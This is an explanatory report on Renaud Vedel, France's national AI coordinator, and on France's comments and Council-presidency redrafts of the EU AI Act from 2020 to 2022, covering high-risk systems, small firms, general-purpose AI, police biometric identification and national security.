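# Renaud Vedel and France's position in the EU AI Act negotiations, 2020 to 2022

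## What did the Commission propose in 2021, and what did Vedel say about regulating AI?

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021 and called it the first legal framework for AI anywhere. From January to June 2022, France chaired the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate laws, and French officials redrafted most of the text. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Renaud Vedel, a senior civil servant, coordinated France's national AI strategy from March 2020 until the summer of 2022. His tenure covered nearly all of the period from the Commission's first outline of AI rules to the end of the French chairmanship.

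Vedel's own opinions are distinct from France's position as one government among 27, and both are distinct from what France wrote as chair. A chair drafts what enough governments will accept, which may differ from what its own ministers would like.

### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission had already raised the idea in February 2020, in a white paper (a discussion document that comes before a bill). Its central suggestion, according to Lawfare, was mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems, and some 1,200 organisations and individuals took part in the public consultation. The white paper classed each application as either high-risk or not, and firms whose products were not high-risk could sign up for a voluntary label. By April 2021 the Commission had replaced these two categories with four levels, which it presented as a pyramid.

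| Level of risk | What belongs there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation; exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people; social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
| High | AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices; AI for listed uses in eight areas, among them recruitment, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts | Requirements before sale, monitoring afterwards |
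| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Duty to tell people what they are dealing with |
| Minimal | Everything else, such as spam filters | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

More than half of the proposal's 85 articles concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk because of its purpose or the product it is part of, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple statistical model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a far more capable model that recommends films is not.

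The duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The rules apply to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so an American company that sells a CV-sorting program to an employer in Lyon would be covered as the provider. It must run a risk-management process for as long as the product is in use, check its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give the customer usable instructions, and design the program so that a person can oversee it. The program must also be suitably accurate and protected against attack. Before selling it, the company must assess its own compliance, enter the program in an EU database, and affix the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. For some other systems,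 such as remote biometric identification, an outside body may have to do the assessment.

The employer in Lyon is the "user", the term in the drafts of 2021 and 2022 for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in their work ("deployer" in the final law). Its duties are lighter. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the program performs, keep the logs, and tell the provider when something goes seriously wrong. Importers and distributors have their own duties. The proposal also covers companies outside the EU if their systems' results are used inside it, but not AI for exclusively military purposes. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

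The Commission added the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under the guidance of a public authority, to ease the burden of the rules on innovative firms. The French presidency later rewrote parts of the proposal, including those on sandboxes and the duties of providers.

### From working party to law

A regulation of this kind becomes law only when the Council and the European Parliament adopt the same text, and each institution first works out its own version.

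In the Council, the work starts with officials. The AI proposal went to the working party on telecommunications and the information society, where diplomats posted to Brussels, with specialists from their capitals, go through a draft article by article. The country that holds the six-month presidency chairs the meetings. It collects objections, orally and in writing, and circulates a compromise text meant to win over the governments that objected. The others comment on that text, and the chair redrafts it. The presidency's power comes mainly from this drafting, because discussion always starts from its text. That power is limited, since a text that strays too far from what the other governments want will not get through, and another country takes over the drafting when the six months end.

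Once the officials have narrowed the disputes, the draft goes to the member states' ambassadors to the EU and then to the ministers responsible for telecommunications. The ministers can also hold a debate along the way to guide the work. Their first debate on this proposal was scheduled for 14 October 2021, nearly six months after the Commission published it, according to an announcement that week in AI-Regulation's *European legislation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Slovenia held the Council presidency at the time, followed by France in January 2022 and Czechia in July. The Council's internal stage ends with a general approach, its agreed position for the talks with the Parliament. This requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ministers agreed their general approach on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, under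 the Czech presidency.

The Parliament meanwhile amends the Commission's proposal in committee and votes on its own position. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council then settle the differences, with the Commission present.

### Vedel's post

Vedel came to AI from the police and the interior ministry. According to GPAI's *Renaud Vedel*, he spent nine years in the national police administration, held the rank of prefect (the senior grade of the French state's territorial service) from 2012, and then served as deputy chief of staff to the interior minister and as adviser to the Prime Minister on security and intelligence. OECD's *Renaud Vedel* adds that, as adviser, he helped to prepare and carry out the Intelligence Act of 2015. That law set the legal terms for surveillance by the French intelligence services and allowed them to run automated analysis on communications data to detect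 terrorist threats. So he had worked on at least one contested law involving algorithms before the AI Act existed. From 2018 he coordinated AI work inside the interior ministry.

Vedel became national coordinator for artificial intelligence on 9 March 2020. In *Nomination de M. Renaud Vedel comme Coordinateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2020), the Prime Minister's office asked him to coordinate the AI strategy across ministries and attached him to the Direction générale des entreprises, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. The OECD profile puts the post at the interior ministry, probably a leftover from his earlier job. The strategy dated from 2018 and had a budget of €1.5 billion over five years. The announcement gave it three priorities: to attract researchers and investment, to spread AI through the economy, and to consolidate an ethical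 model that balanced innovation against fundamental rights. The third priority is close to the subject of the AI Act, but the Prime Minister's office listed no task in Brussels.

By late 2021 Vedel's job was largely about money and training. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) set out the second phase of the strategy on 8 November and named Vedel to lead it. The budget was more than €2 billion over five years, about €1.5 billion of it public, and roughly half of the public money was for training. The plan also put €226 million, including €80 million of public funds, into "trustworthy AI", partly to give manufacturers the technical tools to meet the coming requirements for high-risk systems. Vedel therefore ran a programme that had to prepare French industry for the law, whatever he thought of it. The document's comments on the draft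 regulation are the government's, and three ministers signed its foreword.

Vedel also co-chaired the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that pooled expert advice on AI but had no power to make rules. PNRIA (2020), the newsletter of France's AI research programme, reported that GPAI launched in June 2020 with fifteen founding members and more than 120 experts.

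Vedel was not France's negotiator. Under the EU treaties, each country is represented in the Council by someone of ministerial rank, who casts its vote. In late 2021, the digital portfolio in the French government belonged to Cédric O, the secretary of state for the digital transition. In the working party, France is represented by diplomats from its permanent representation in Brussels. They take their instructions from the Secrétariat général des affaires européennes, an office under the Prime Minister that combines the ministries' views into one French position. As a coordinator inside the economy ministry, Vedel was well placed to contribute to that position and was probably consulted. How much he shaped it is undocumented, so France's demands in the Council can't be taken as evidence of his opinions.

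### His recorded statements

The earliest talk on record from Vedel's time in the post was about where France was behind in adopting AI and how it might catch up, and had almost nothing to do with law. On 29 June 2020 he and his deputy, Nicolas Amar, spoke at the online conference of the French association for artificial intelligence. ActuIA (2020), a French trade publication, reported their remarks jointly, so it is unclear which of them said what. They reviewed the strategy and wanted to widen it to include local authorities and more professions, and to add education and the environment to its sectors. They assured teachers that nobody planned to take them out of the classroom. They also wanted more AI specialists trained to bachelor's level, and help for people whose jobs would change.

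Two weeks later, on 15 July 2020, Vedel joined an online panel to discuss regulation and the Commission's white paper on AI (the date is from *Renaud Vedel*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF). The Center for Data Innovation, a research group within ITIF, an American think tank, hosted it. The other speakers were Irina Orssich, who led a team on AI at the Commission; Kees van der Klauw of the Netherlands AI Coalition; Janne Elvelid of Facebook; and Eline Chivot, an analyst at the Center. Orssich presented early results of the consultation. Only 3% of respondents thought existing EU law dealt adequately with the concerns about AI. While 85% favoured some form of assessment before a system goes on sale, only 43% wanted to limit compulsory requirements to high-risk AI.

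Vedel's remarks there are known from *Event Recap*, a summary Chivot wrote for the Center's website. It has to be read with some care because she paraphrases him throughout, took part in the event herself, and worked for its host, which had framed the event around European competitiveness. *Event Recap* attributes two points to Vedel alone. He said that the EU's digital single market was not yet a reality, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, predated the current wave of AI.

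Vedel's remark about the single market could support arguments for or against a European AI law. A start-up that faces different rules in each country gains from a single law, and the Commission gave this reason for proposing a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. But a firm that already struggles to sell across borders may also be least able to meet new obligations. Chivot does not record which argument Vedel had in mind, if either.

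Vedel's point about the GDPR's age is roughly right. The Commission proposed the law in January 2012, and the EU adopted it in April 2016. The French government's strategy document dates the acceleration of AI from 2015, the year it gives for the program AlphaGo's victory over a human player of the board game Go. Most of the drafting therefore came before the boom, though the final vote did not. It is less clear what Vedel thought should follow. The passage goes on to argue that strict rules would hold back computer vision and language processing in Europe, and that the EU should relax some of the GDPR's limits on collecting and using personal data. It reads as one continuous argument, but Chivot names no speaker after the remark on the law's age, so these views may not be Vedel's. Chivot also names no speaker for the warning that a burdensome legal framework would keep European start-ups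 from growing.

She credits two further positions to Vedel and van der Klauw together. They said that member states had a key part in carrying out the EU's approach to AI, and should harmonise their national strategies, pool resources and share results so that countries with less technology of their own would also benefit. This was about public programmes like the one Vedel ran, not harmonised legal duties on companies. Both men also agreed with Orssich on the need for a clear framework that promotes innovation, and for controlled environments for testing and experiment. The Commission's proposal provided for such environments nine months later, as regulatory sandboxes. Their agreement with Orssich is the closest the summary comes to giving Vedel's view on the future law, but the summary doesn't record how strict he thought the framework should be.

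Chivot also writes that the French strategy urged companies to use a GDPR clause that let them reuse personal data in the public interest, in health, defence, the environment and transport, and that this remained an isolated effort. She does not attribute this passage, but it probably reports Vedel's remarks, since no other speaker she names represented the French government. It describes a use of the existing privacy law and does not show that he wanted a weaker one. The line that innovators should be free to "make mistakes first and apologize later" appears in her account of the Dutch approach, so it should not be attributed to Vedel.

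All of this was a response to the white paper, before the Commission had proposed the four risk levels, the list of high-risk uses and the fines. On 10 December 2021, eight months after the proposal and three weeks before the French presidency began, Vedel was scheduled to speak at an online conference about regulating AI in Europe. The programme, Université Paris-Saclay's *La régulation de l'IA en Europe* (2021), lists his 25-minute talk at the start of the day, before academic talks on the proposal's definition of AI and its pyramid of risks. The title of his talk referred to the strategic importance of language technology for the public sector, "between" digital transformation, support for innovation and the regulation of high-risk AI. He was therefore using the Commission's high-risk category to present his subject by then, but the title does not show whether he thought the category too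 broad, too narrow or about right. His known quoted comments on the April 2021 text date from 2024 and 2025, after he had left the post. Parliamentary hearings and the trade press from the months between the proposal and his departure may contain earlier ones.

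## What did France change for high-risk systems and small firms?

France submitted its demands in writing before it took over the Council presidency. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, asked the other governments to comment by 26 October on the proposal's first 29 articles and first four annexes. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of more than 450 pages, contains the replies of 17 governments, including France. A companion table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), covers Hungary and Ireland and includes additional French comments. The Council removed passages from both tables before releasing them, often along with the name of the country, so France may have asked for more than the public versions show.

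### France's comments as a member state

The Commission defined an AI system in Article 3 as software that pursues objectives set by people, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and uses at least one technique from Annex I. The annex has three groups of techniques: (a) machine learning; (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote; and (c) statistics, search and optimisation.

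France called this definition too broad and suggested deleting group (b). For example, a recruitment program that rejects every applicant without a certain diploma because a programmer wrote that rule could count as AI under the Commission's definition, but probably would not without group (b). As a fallback, France suggested deleting (b) only for products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Denmark and Sweden objected to group (c) as well, and Portugal complained that the annex covered practically all computational techniques. No legible French comment addresses group (c).

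France also thought that the definition of a provider might include researchers and open-source developers. The Commission's wording covered anyone who develops a system "with a view to" placing it on the market, a phrase France considered far too broad.

Under Article 6 of the Commission's text, every use listed in Annex III is high-risk. France proposed that a listed system should count as high-risk only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Denmark and Czechia asked for something similar. The change would exempt harmless tools, such as a program that only spots duplicate job applications. But the French comment did not say who would judge whether a system poses such a risk. If providers made that judgment, they would have an interest in finding their own products harmless.

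France also wanted more control over the list of high-risk uses. The Commission proposed to add new uses through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law that either the Parliament or the Council can block. France preferred implementing acts, which would require the Commission to consult the member states first, and it wanted the updates at fixed intervals. It argued that, legally, adding to the list would only apply the law and would not change anything essential in it. France wrote that only the Council, not the Parliament, should therefore have a say, which would have removed the Parliament's veto. Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands also asked for implementing acts. Czechia wanted the list in the articles themselves, so that only a new law could change it.

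France had few comments yet on the list itself. It wrote "Ongoing work by FR experts" next to many entries, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and much of policing. Under employment, the Commission had listed all software that allocates tasks to workers, but France wanted to cover only allocation based on individual behaviour. This would still cover a program that gives slow workers fewer shifts, but not one that sends the nearest driver to a customer.

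France also pointed out that the requirements for high-risk systems can conflict, for example accuracy with robustness, or privacy with fairness. A firm that wants to check whether its CV-screening tool disadvantages women needs to know which applicants are women, yet the GDPR requires it to hold as little personal data as it can. France proposed that developers could balance such requirements against each other, provided they were explicit about how they did so. It also wanted that GDPR principle, called data minimisation, interpreted in light of a system's whole life cycle, because developers have to keep some training and test data for as long as the system is in use.

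These requests were fairly moderate compared with those of some other member states. Czechia suggested deleting the whole part on high-risk systems unless the Commission could prove the need for it, while Austria wanted to add insurance, personalised pricing and virtual shopping assistants to the high-risk list.

### Cédric O's case to the Parliament

On 10 February 2022 Cédric O, the French secretary of state for the digital transition, presented the presidency's digital priorities to the European Parliament's special committee on AI. According to Agence Europe's *AI, French Presidency of EU Council wants to avoid risk*, the presidency wanted to avoid crowding out systems developed by European companies. O said Europe faced two contradictory demands, and began with the technology gap, referring to the world's ten largest companies.

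The worry makes sense even though the AI Act treats European and foreign providers alike. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to write the documentation once, however many customers it has, so a large American firm can spread the expense over more sales than a French start-up can. But this disadvantage comes from size, so a small American firm would face it too. Relief aimed at small firms addresses it directly, while softer requirements for everyone also help the large companies that O was worried about.

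### France as chair

Slovenia had already redrafted Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, which contain the definition of AI, the bans and the list of high-risk uses. France opened its presidency with a discussion of that text on 11 January 2022. It then redrafted Articles 8 to 85 and the remaining annexes in instalments, finishing in May. France described the result in its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022).

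France did not rewrite the parts it had criticised most directly as a member state, and the disputes over the definition of AI and the high-risk list were still open in May. Some governments still found the definition ambiguous and too broad to separate AI from ordinary software. Some also feared that the general wording of the high-risk list would catch harmless systems. The presidency did not name these governments, and wrote only that both questions mattered to the design of the law and needed more discussion. The second draft it promised for June covered the innovation measures and did not change the definition.

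France also did not get the implementing acts it wanted. The Commission kept its delegated powers, which some governments still thought too wide, but it now had to report regularly to the Parliament and the Council on whether the lists in Annexes I and III needed changing.

The French presidency wrote that it had made many of the requirements for high-risk systems "less strict or less burdensome", and gave data quality as an example. The Commission's text called for data sets that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". At least ten governments had objected to this in the autumn. Estonia said that perfect data sets are generally impossible, and Sweden said that a system for detecting hate speech may need messy data to learn from. The Commission had told the governments that it did not mean the phrase literally. France was doing its job as chair by responding to other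 governments' objections, and the public tables contain no French complaint about the phrase.

In its draft, the French presidency also reduced the technical documentation required of small and medium-sized firms and acknowledged that some requirements may be incompatible. Its examples, accuracy against robustness and data minimisation against fairness, had appeared in France's own comments a few months earlier. This is the clearest case of a French demand reappearing in the presidency's text. The presidency presented the change as flexibility for providers, and its summary omits the condition that they state explicitly how they balance such requirements.

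The change to risk management probably matters more. Under the Commission's Article 9, a provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of its system, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The French draft limited this duty to risks that are connected with the system's development and that the provider can address by reasonable and realistic measures. Portugal had asked to widen the duty by adding a step in which providers would assess harm to society at large.

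AI products often pass through several companies. Under the Commission's text, a customer or reseller takes over the provider's duties if it sells the system under its own name, changes its purpose or modifies it substantially. As a member state, France had wanted a substantial modification to count only if it might affect compliance. As chair, it clarified when another party becomes the provider and added rules to help providers and users cooperate. It also tried to clarify how responsibilities under the AI Act relate to those under the GDPR.

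Some governments had complained that the procedures for assessing compliance were too complicated. France simplified them for each type of high-risk system but kept the basic method, which the EU also uses for the safety of ordinary products. A new article required the Commission to publish guidance on the high-risk requirements, the bans and what counts as a substantial modification. Spain had argued in the autumn that without such guidance, small firms would have to hire expensive consultants.

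The Commission had proposed a European AI Board that it would chair. In the French draft, the Board is made up of member state representatives and independent experts, and one of the state representatives chairs it. The Board also advises the Commission on changes to the high-risk list and to the list of techniques in the definition of AI. This gave member states some of the influence over the lists that France had sought, but only in an advisory role. Czechia and Denmark had also asked for the Board to have a larger role.

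France also dropped the requirement that each country name a single national supervisory authority, and gave governments more time to set up their part of the system. The presidency described the longer deadline as applying to these national arrangements, so it is not evidence that companies' duties would start later. Some governments still doubted whether enforcement spread over 27 countries would work online, and the presidency left that question open.

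France lowered the fines for small and medium-sized firms and start-ups, citing their importance to the AI industry and their particular constraints. The presidency's summary does not give the new amounts.

### Testing and the exemption for very small firms

France substantially rewrote the innovation measures. Its draft made clear that tests in the regulatory sandboxes could also take place in real conditions, for example with real job applicants instead of old CVs.

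A second change allowed firms to test systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, without an authority's direct supervision. A provider has to show that its system performs properly before putting it into service, but some faults appear only in use. A CV-screening tool may work well on an employer's past applications but badly on the next year's, when the jobs and the applicants have changed. In the autumn, Portugal had asked for an article on field testing.

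Testing outside a sandbox was subject to specific conditions, but the presidency's summary does not list them or mention any time limits. These details matter because a trial of a few weeks with applicants who have agreed to take part is a reasonable way to find faults, while one that runs for years on people without their knowledge would be hard to tell from ordinary use.

The third measure exempted microenterprises from the requirement to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing and testing products, managing data, reporting incidents and assigning responsibility. The presidency called this requirement one of the main costs of the law for very small firms. In EU law, a microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, and a firm that belongs to a larger group usually has to include the group's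 figures.

### An eight-person firm

Suppose a firm in Nantes with eight employees and a turnover of €1 million sells a program that ranks CVs for employers. The program uses machine learning, so the dispute over the definition of AI doesn't affect it. The Commission's list classes it as high-risk, and the presidency reported no change on that point.

| What the firm owes | Commission's text | French text |
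|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Covers known and foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse | Covers development risks the firm can reasonably address |
| Training data | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete | Less strict standard |
| Technical documentation | Full file | Lighter file |
| Quality management system | Yes, in proportion to the firm's size | No |
| Assessment before sale | By the firm itself | By the firm itself, with simpler rules |
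| Trials on real applicants | No specific rules | Allowed in a sandbox, or outside one under conditions |
| Maximum fine | €30 million for faulty data practices, €20 million for most other breaches | Lower |

The fines show why small firms were worried. Under the Commission's text, faulty data practices carried the same maximum fine as breaching the bans. For this firm, 6% of turnover is €60,000, so the maximum would be the fixed €30 million, equal to thirty years of sales. An authority would be unlikely to fine an eight-person firm that much, and the Commission's text required authorities to consider the economic viability of small providers. Even so, an investor or insurer might well look at the maximum.

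Not needing a quality management system would probably save the firm the most daily work, because it would no longer have to write and maintain procedures designed for much larger manufacturers. The self-assessment should also be shorter, because the Commission's procedure begins with a check of that system.

Most of the provider's other duties remain, some in a lighter form. The exemption covers how the firm organises itself, but the requirements for the program still apply. The firm would also lose the exemption once it had ten employees, because it would no longer be a microenterprise.

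### Did the changes weaken protection?

France's changes loosened the requirements on paper, and the presidency itself used the phrase "less strict". It argued that the law had to balance safety and fundamental rights against growth, competitiveness and innovation, and that other EU laws, such as the GDPR and consumer law, already applied to AI.

Some changes reduced protection more than others. Dropping the requirement for error-free data removed little protection, since nobody could have met it. The limit on risk management is harder to defend. If a program for ranking job applicants works well in tests but recruiters start following its scores without reading the CVs, its developer could argue that this risk comes from how employers use the program, not from its development. Employers have duties of their own, but they know much less than the developer about the program's weaknesses.

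The exemption for microenterprises has a similar difficulty. The Commission classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, which largely determines whom they can hurt. The provider's headcount is a poor guide to this. A firm of eight people can sell a program to hundreds of employers, and a fault in it could then affect tens of thousands of applicants. France could reply that the program itself must still meet the requirements. That is a fair answer for the first version sold, but a weaker one for later versions, because the written procedures are there partly to make sure that somebody repeats the tests after each update and reports what goes wrong.

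The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Austria had pointed out in the Council of the EU's table that this leaves a gap when a person is meaningfully involved, such as a recruiter who looks at a score and then decides. Anti-discrimination law still protects an applicant in that case, but she can use it only if she suspects that the program treated her unfairly. Portugal noted that the proposal did not oblige the employer to explain the decision to her.

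## How did France treat general-purpose AI, policing and national security?

Classifying AI by its purpose works for a program that ranks job applicants, but less well for one that turns speech into text, because hospitals, broadcasters and recruiters could all use it. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for such general-purpose AI systems. Slovenia wrote the first ones in November 2021, and France replaced them less than six months later.

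### General-purpose AI

Slovenia's compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added Article 52a. Under that article, selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself trigger any duties. The duties fell on whoever gave the system a regulated purpose. A firm that built speech recognition into a high-risk product became the provider, even if it had not modified the software, and the same applied to open-source software. The original supplier had duties only if it marketed the system for a regulated use. Slovenia reasoned in a recital, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, that a general-purpose system has no "intended purpose" in the sense of the law. The recital appears in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note by the European think tank Open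 Future.

On 13 May 2022, France replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022). All the French drafts from that spring share this title, so readers can distinguish them only by date.

France defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech or images, generating audio or video, answering questions or translating. The definition does not depend on size or power, so it covers a small translation program as well as a large language model. It also covers open-source software and pre-trained models that the customer still has to adjust.

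Article 4b imposed duties only where a general-purpose system "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. This test was still broad, because a speech-recognition system could end up in a recruitment tool, a courtroom or a border post whether or not its supplier intended that.

A supplier that met this test had to comply, in whole or in part, with all the requirements for high-risk systems except automatic logging and human oversight. France probably left these two out because both depend on the finished product. The supplier could assess its own compliance and did not need a quality management system. But it had to register the system, affix the CE mark, monitor the system after sale and keep the documentation for ten years. Because the system had no single purpose, the supplier had to judge the system's risks against all its possible high-risk uses.

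If another firm planned to use the system in a high-risk product, the supplier also had to cooperate with that firm and give it the information it needed to comply. The supplier could still protect its trade secrets and intellectual property.

Under Article 4c, a supplier was exempt from these duties if its instructions explicitly ruled out all high-risk uses. It had to exclude them in good faith, and the exclusion was invalid if it had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. If it learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse, it had to take measures to stop them. France also exempted all micro, small and medium-sized suppliers from Article 4b. In EU law, a medium-sized company has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million.

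### Speech recognition in a recruitment tool

Suppose the eight-person firm in Nantes that sells a CV-ranking program adds a tool for recorded interviews. Another company's speech-recognition system transcribes applicants' answers, and the firm's own software scores the transcripts. If the speech recognition makes more mistakes with foreign accents, applicants with those accents will get garbled transcripts and lower scores. The firm can discover this by testing, but it probably can't fix it, because the supplier controls the model and its training data.

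| Supplier of the speech recognition | Duties under Slovenia's text | Duties under France's text |
|---|---|---|
| Large company that permits high-risk uses | None, unless it markets the system for such a use | All of Article 4b, including information for the Nantes firm |
| Large company that rules out high-risk uses in good faith | None | None under Article 4b, but it must act on signs of widespread misuse |
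| Small or medium-sized company | None, unless it markets the system for a high-risk use | None under Article 4b |

In each case the Nantes firm is the provider of the recruitment tool and has a provider's duties. The best argument for the French version is that, under Slovenia's text, the firm had to answer for the accuracy of a component it could not inspect, and the supplier could refuse to tell it anything. The supplier knows which voices it trained the system on, and if it fixes the problem once, every customer benefits. In the Council of the EU's progress report, the presidency argued in similar terms for a fair division of responsibilities along the supply chain.

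The main objection is that France would regulate systems whose suppliers never meant them for high-risk uses. A supplier may know little about the settings where its system is used, and a mistake that hardly matters in the subtitles of a cooking video could be disastrous in an asylum interview. Finland had made a related point in the Council of the EU's table of comments in the autumn of 2021. It wanted the law to leave harmless uses alone even when they share components with dangerous ones. Image recognition that identifies members of an ethnic minority might deserve a ban, it wrote, but a car can use the same technology to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag.

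France answered this objection with Article 4c, but the article was awkwardly drafted. The supplier of a popular speech-recognition system can nearly always guess that some customer will use it to assess job applicants. That knowledge would defeat almost any exclusion if the article were read strictly, while a generous reading would let every supplier opt out with a sentence in the manual. Under the generous reading, the Nantes firm would get no help from the supplier, although it would know that it needed a different product.

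The exemption for smaller suppliers is harder to defend. Microenterprises kept most of their duties for high-risk systems, but this exemption removed every duty in Article 4b, including the relatively light one of informing customers. If the speech recognition came from a company with 200 employees, the Nantes firm would have to negotiate for that information in its contract.

The working party discussed the new articles on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The progress report is dated 16 May, so its favourable description of the articles is the presidency's own and does not show that the other governments agreed. The articles also do not show what France wanted as a member state. The governments had sent in their comments in October 2021, before Article 52a existed. In 2023 the French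 government resisted binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind chatbots.

### Live facial recognition and the police

The Commission proposed to ban the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as a camera that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. It allowed three exceptions, each only where strictly necessary: searching for particular victims of crime, such as missing children; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety; and finding suspects in serious crimes. The police would need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use, except in urgent cases, when they could ask during or afterwards. A country would also have to pass its own law before its police could use any of the exceptions.

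Some governments wanted this text to be stricter, while others wanted it to be looser. In the Council of the EU's table, Belgium favoured a more general ban on real-time recognition in public places, and Slovakia suggested considering a moratorium for the police. Czechia wanted an exception for places such as airports, and Spain wanted one for major sporting events and summits. Sweden complained that the text restricted the police more than private users.

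France circulated its policing draft on 4 April 2022 for a meeting on 7 April, to which it had also invited justice and home affairs officials. The draft distinguishes biometric identification from verification. A passport gate that checks whether a traveller matches the photo in her passport only verifies who she is, so it falls outside the definition of identification. So does a system that confirms someone's identity only to let them use a device or service, or enter a building. In the Council of the EU's consolidated draft of 15 June, France justified excluding these systems on the grounds that they affect fundamental rights less than identification systems, which may process the data of a large number of people.

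France also specified that "real-time" identification happens instantly or almost instantly, and it kept a recital against evading the ban through minor delays. Searching last night's security footage remained outside the ban, as in the Commission's text. Austria had objected to this distinction because it considered searches of stored footage similarly intrusive. France deleted the definition of after-the-fact identification, explaining that no article used the term. It also simplified the definition of biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by characteristics such as age or ethnic origin, and moved the examples into a recital.

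The changes to the ban itself matter more. The Commission's proposal allowed police to use live identification to look for suspects in crimes listed in the European arrest warrant law, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. Several governments thought this list unsuitable. Czechia said it omitted deliberate damage to a dam or the electricity grid. Spain said it omitted sexual abuse, and thought fraud too minor to justify live identification. France kept the list and added other specific offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years. This fills the gaps Czechia and Spain described, but it leaves fraud in and could bring in more ordinary crimes. In France, for example, theft by two people acting together carries a sentence of up to five years. Police use would still have to be strictly necessary, and each country would still have to specify the offences in its own law.

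A second change, new paragraph 4a, lifted the ban for identity checks when someone refuses to identify themselves to the police, or is unable to, and the law allows officers to check their identity. France put the paragraph in square brackets to mark it for further discussion. There is a reasonable case for the exception, because checking the face of an unconscious accident victim is quite different from scanning a crowd. But it also covers a protester who refuses to give her name, and the paragraph does not mention a serious crime. Since the exception lifts the ban entirely, the police would probably not need a judge's approval under the AI Act either, although France's explanatory note left national rules on identity checks in place. In June, France added an explanation of such checks to a recital and included immigration and asylum authorities in it.

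### Urgent cases and emotion recognition

The French draft also has a new rule for high-risk systems that have not gone through the usual compliance assessment. The Commission had allowed national authorities to permit the use of such a system for exceptional reasons, such as public security. France let the police start using it in an urgent case and request permission afterwards. This rule is separate from the Commission's urgent procedure for live identification, though the two are easy to confuse.

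After a bombing, for example, detectives might want to use a new program that searches thousands of hours of video for a suspect. People could die while the police waited for paperwork. But nobody would have completed the required checks on the program, and the police might arrest the wrong person before an authority refused permission. The final law partly addresses this problem by requiring the police to stop using the system and discard its results if permission is refused. In explaining its draft, France mentioned only greater flexibility for the police and consistency with other rules.

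France also made an exception to the duty to tell people when emotion recognition is used on them. Emotion recognition systems try to infer feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The exception covers systems that the law permits in criminal investigations, so detectives could analyse a suspect's voice for signs of stress without telling him. The police would still need a legal basis for this in other law.

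Secrecy is useful in an investigation, but a suspect who does not know that software judged him nervous can't challenge the result if it is wrong. Slovakia doubted that the technology was reliable enough and wanted to add it to the article on bans, but France did not do so in its draft.

Most of France's smaller changes also gave the police more freedom. The police could put less information about their high-risk systems in the EU database and keep operational information confidential. Each country could choose either its data protection authority or the body that already supervised its police to oversee police use of AI. France reversed the order in which the text listed these options so that data protection authorities no longer seemed the default. But France also specified that the two people who must confirm a biometric match have to do so separately, and it made clear that countries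 could demand more transparency than the AI Act did.

The presidency wrote in the Council of the EU's progress report that some governments still wanted stricter limits on the police and others wanted looser ones. A few had also asked for a separate law or chapter on policing and related work, but the great majority preferred to keep the police under the same law as everyone else.

### National security

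The Commission's exclusion for military AI did not mention national security. Slovenia added an explicit national security exclusion in its text of 29 November 2021, a month before France took over the presidency. The Council of the EU cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union as the legal basis. Under that article, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

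France had asked for something similar as a member state, but so had many others. In the Council of the EU's table, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden called for an explicit exclusion. France proposed a sentence in the preamble stating that the law did not affect Article 4(2). The Commission had told the governments that national security was outside the law by nature. France replied that several institutions feared the EU's Court of Justice might disagree unless the text said so. France added that it was open to other wording.

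In the same place, France also asked for the preamble to state that the law should allow "justified, proportionate and controlled" uses of AI to protect the public. It asked that the transparency duties not force anyone to publish information that had to stay secret in the public interest. It wanted security forces to remain free to adapt their AI tools when criminal groups used AI. Finally, it asked for a written statement that prisons are not publicly accessible places, an interpretation the Commission had already agreed with. This would keep prisons outside the ban on live identification.

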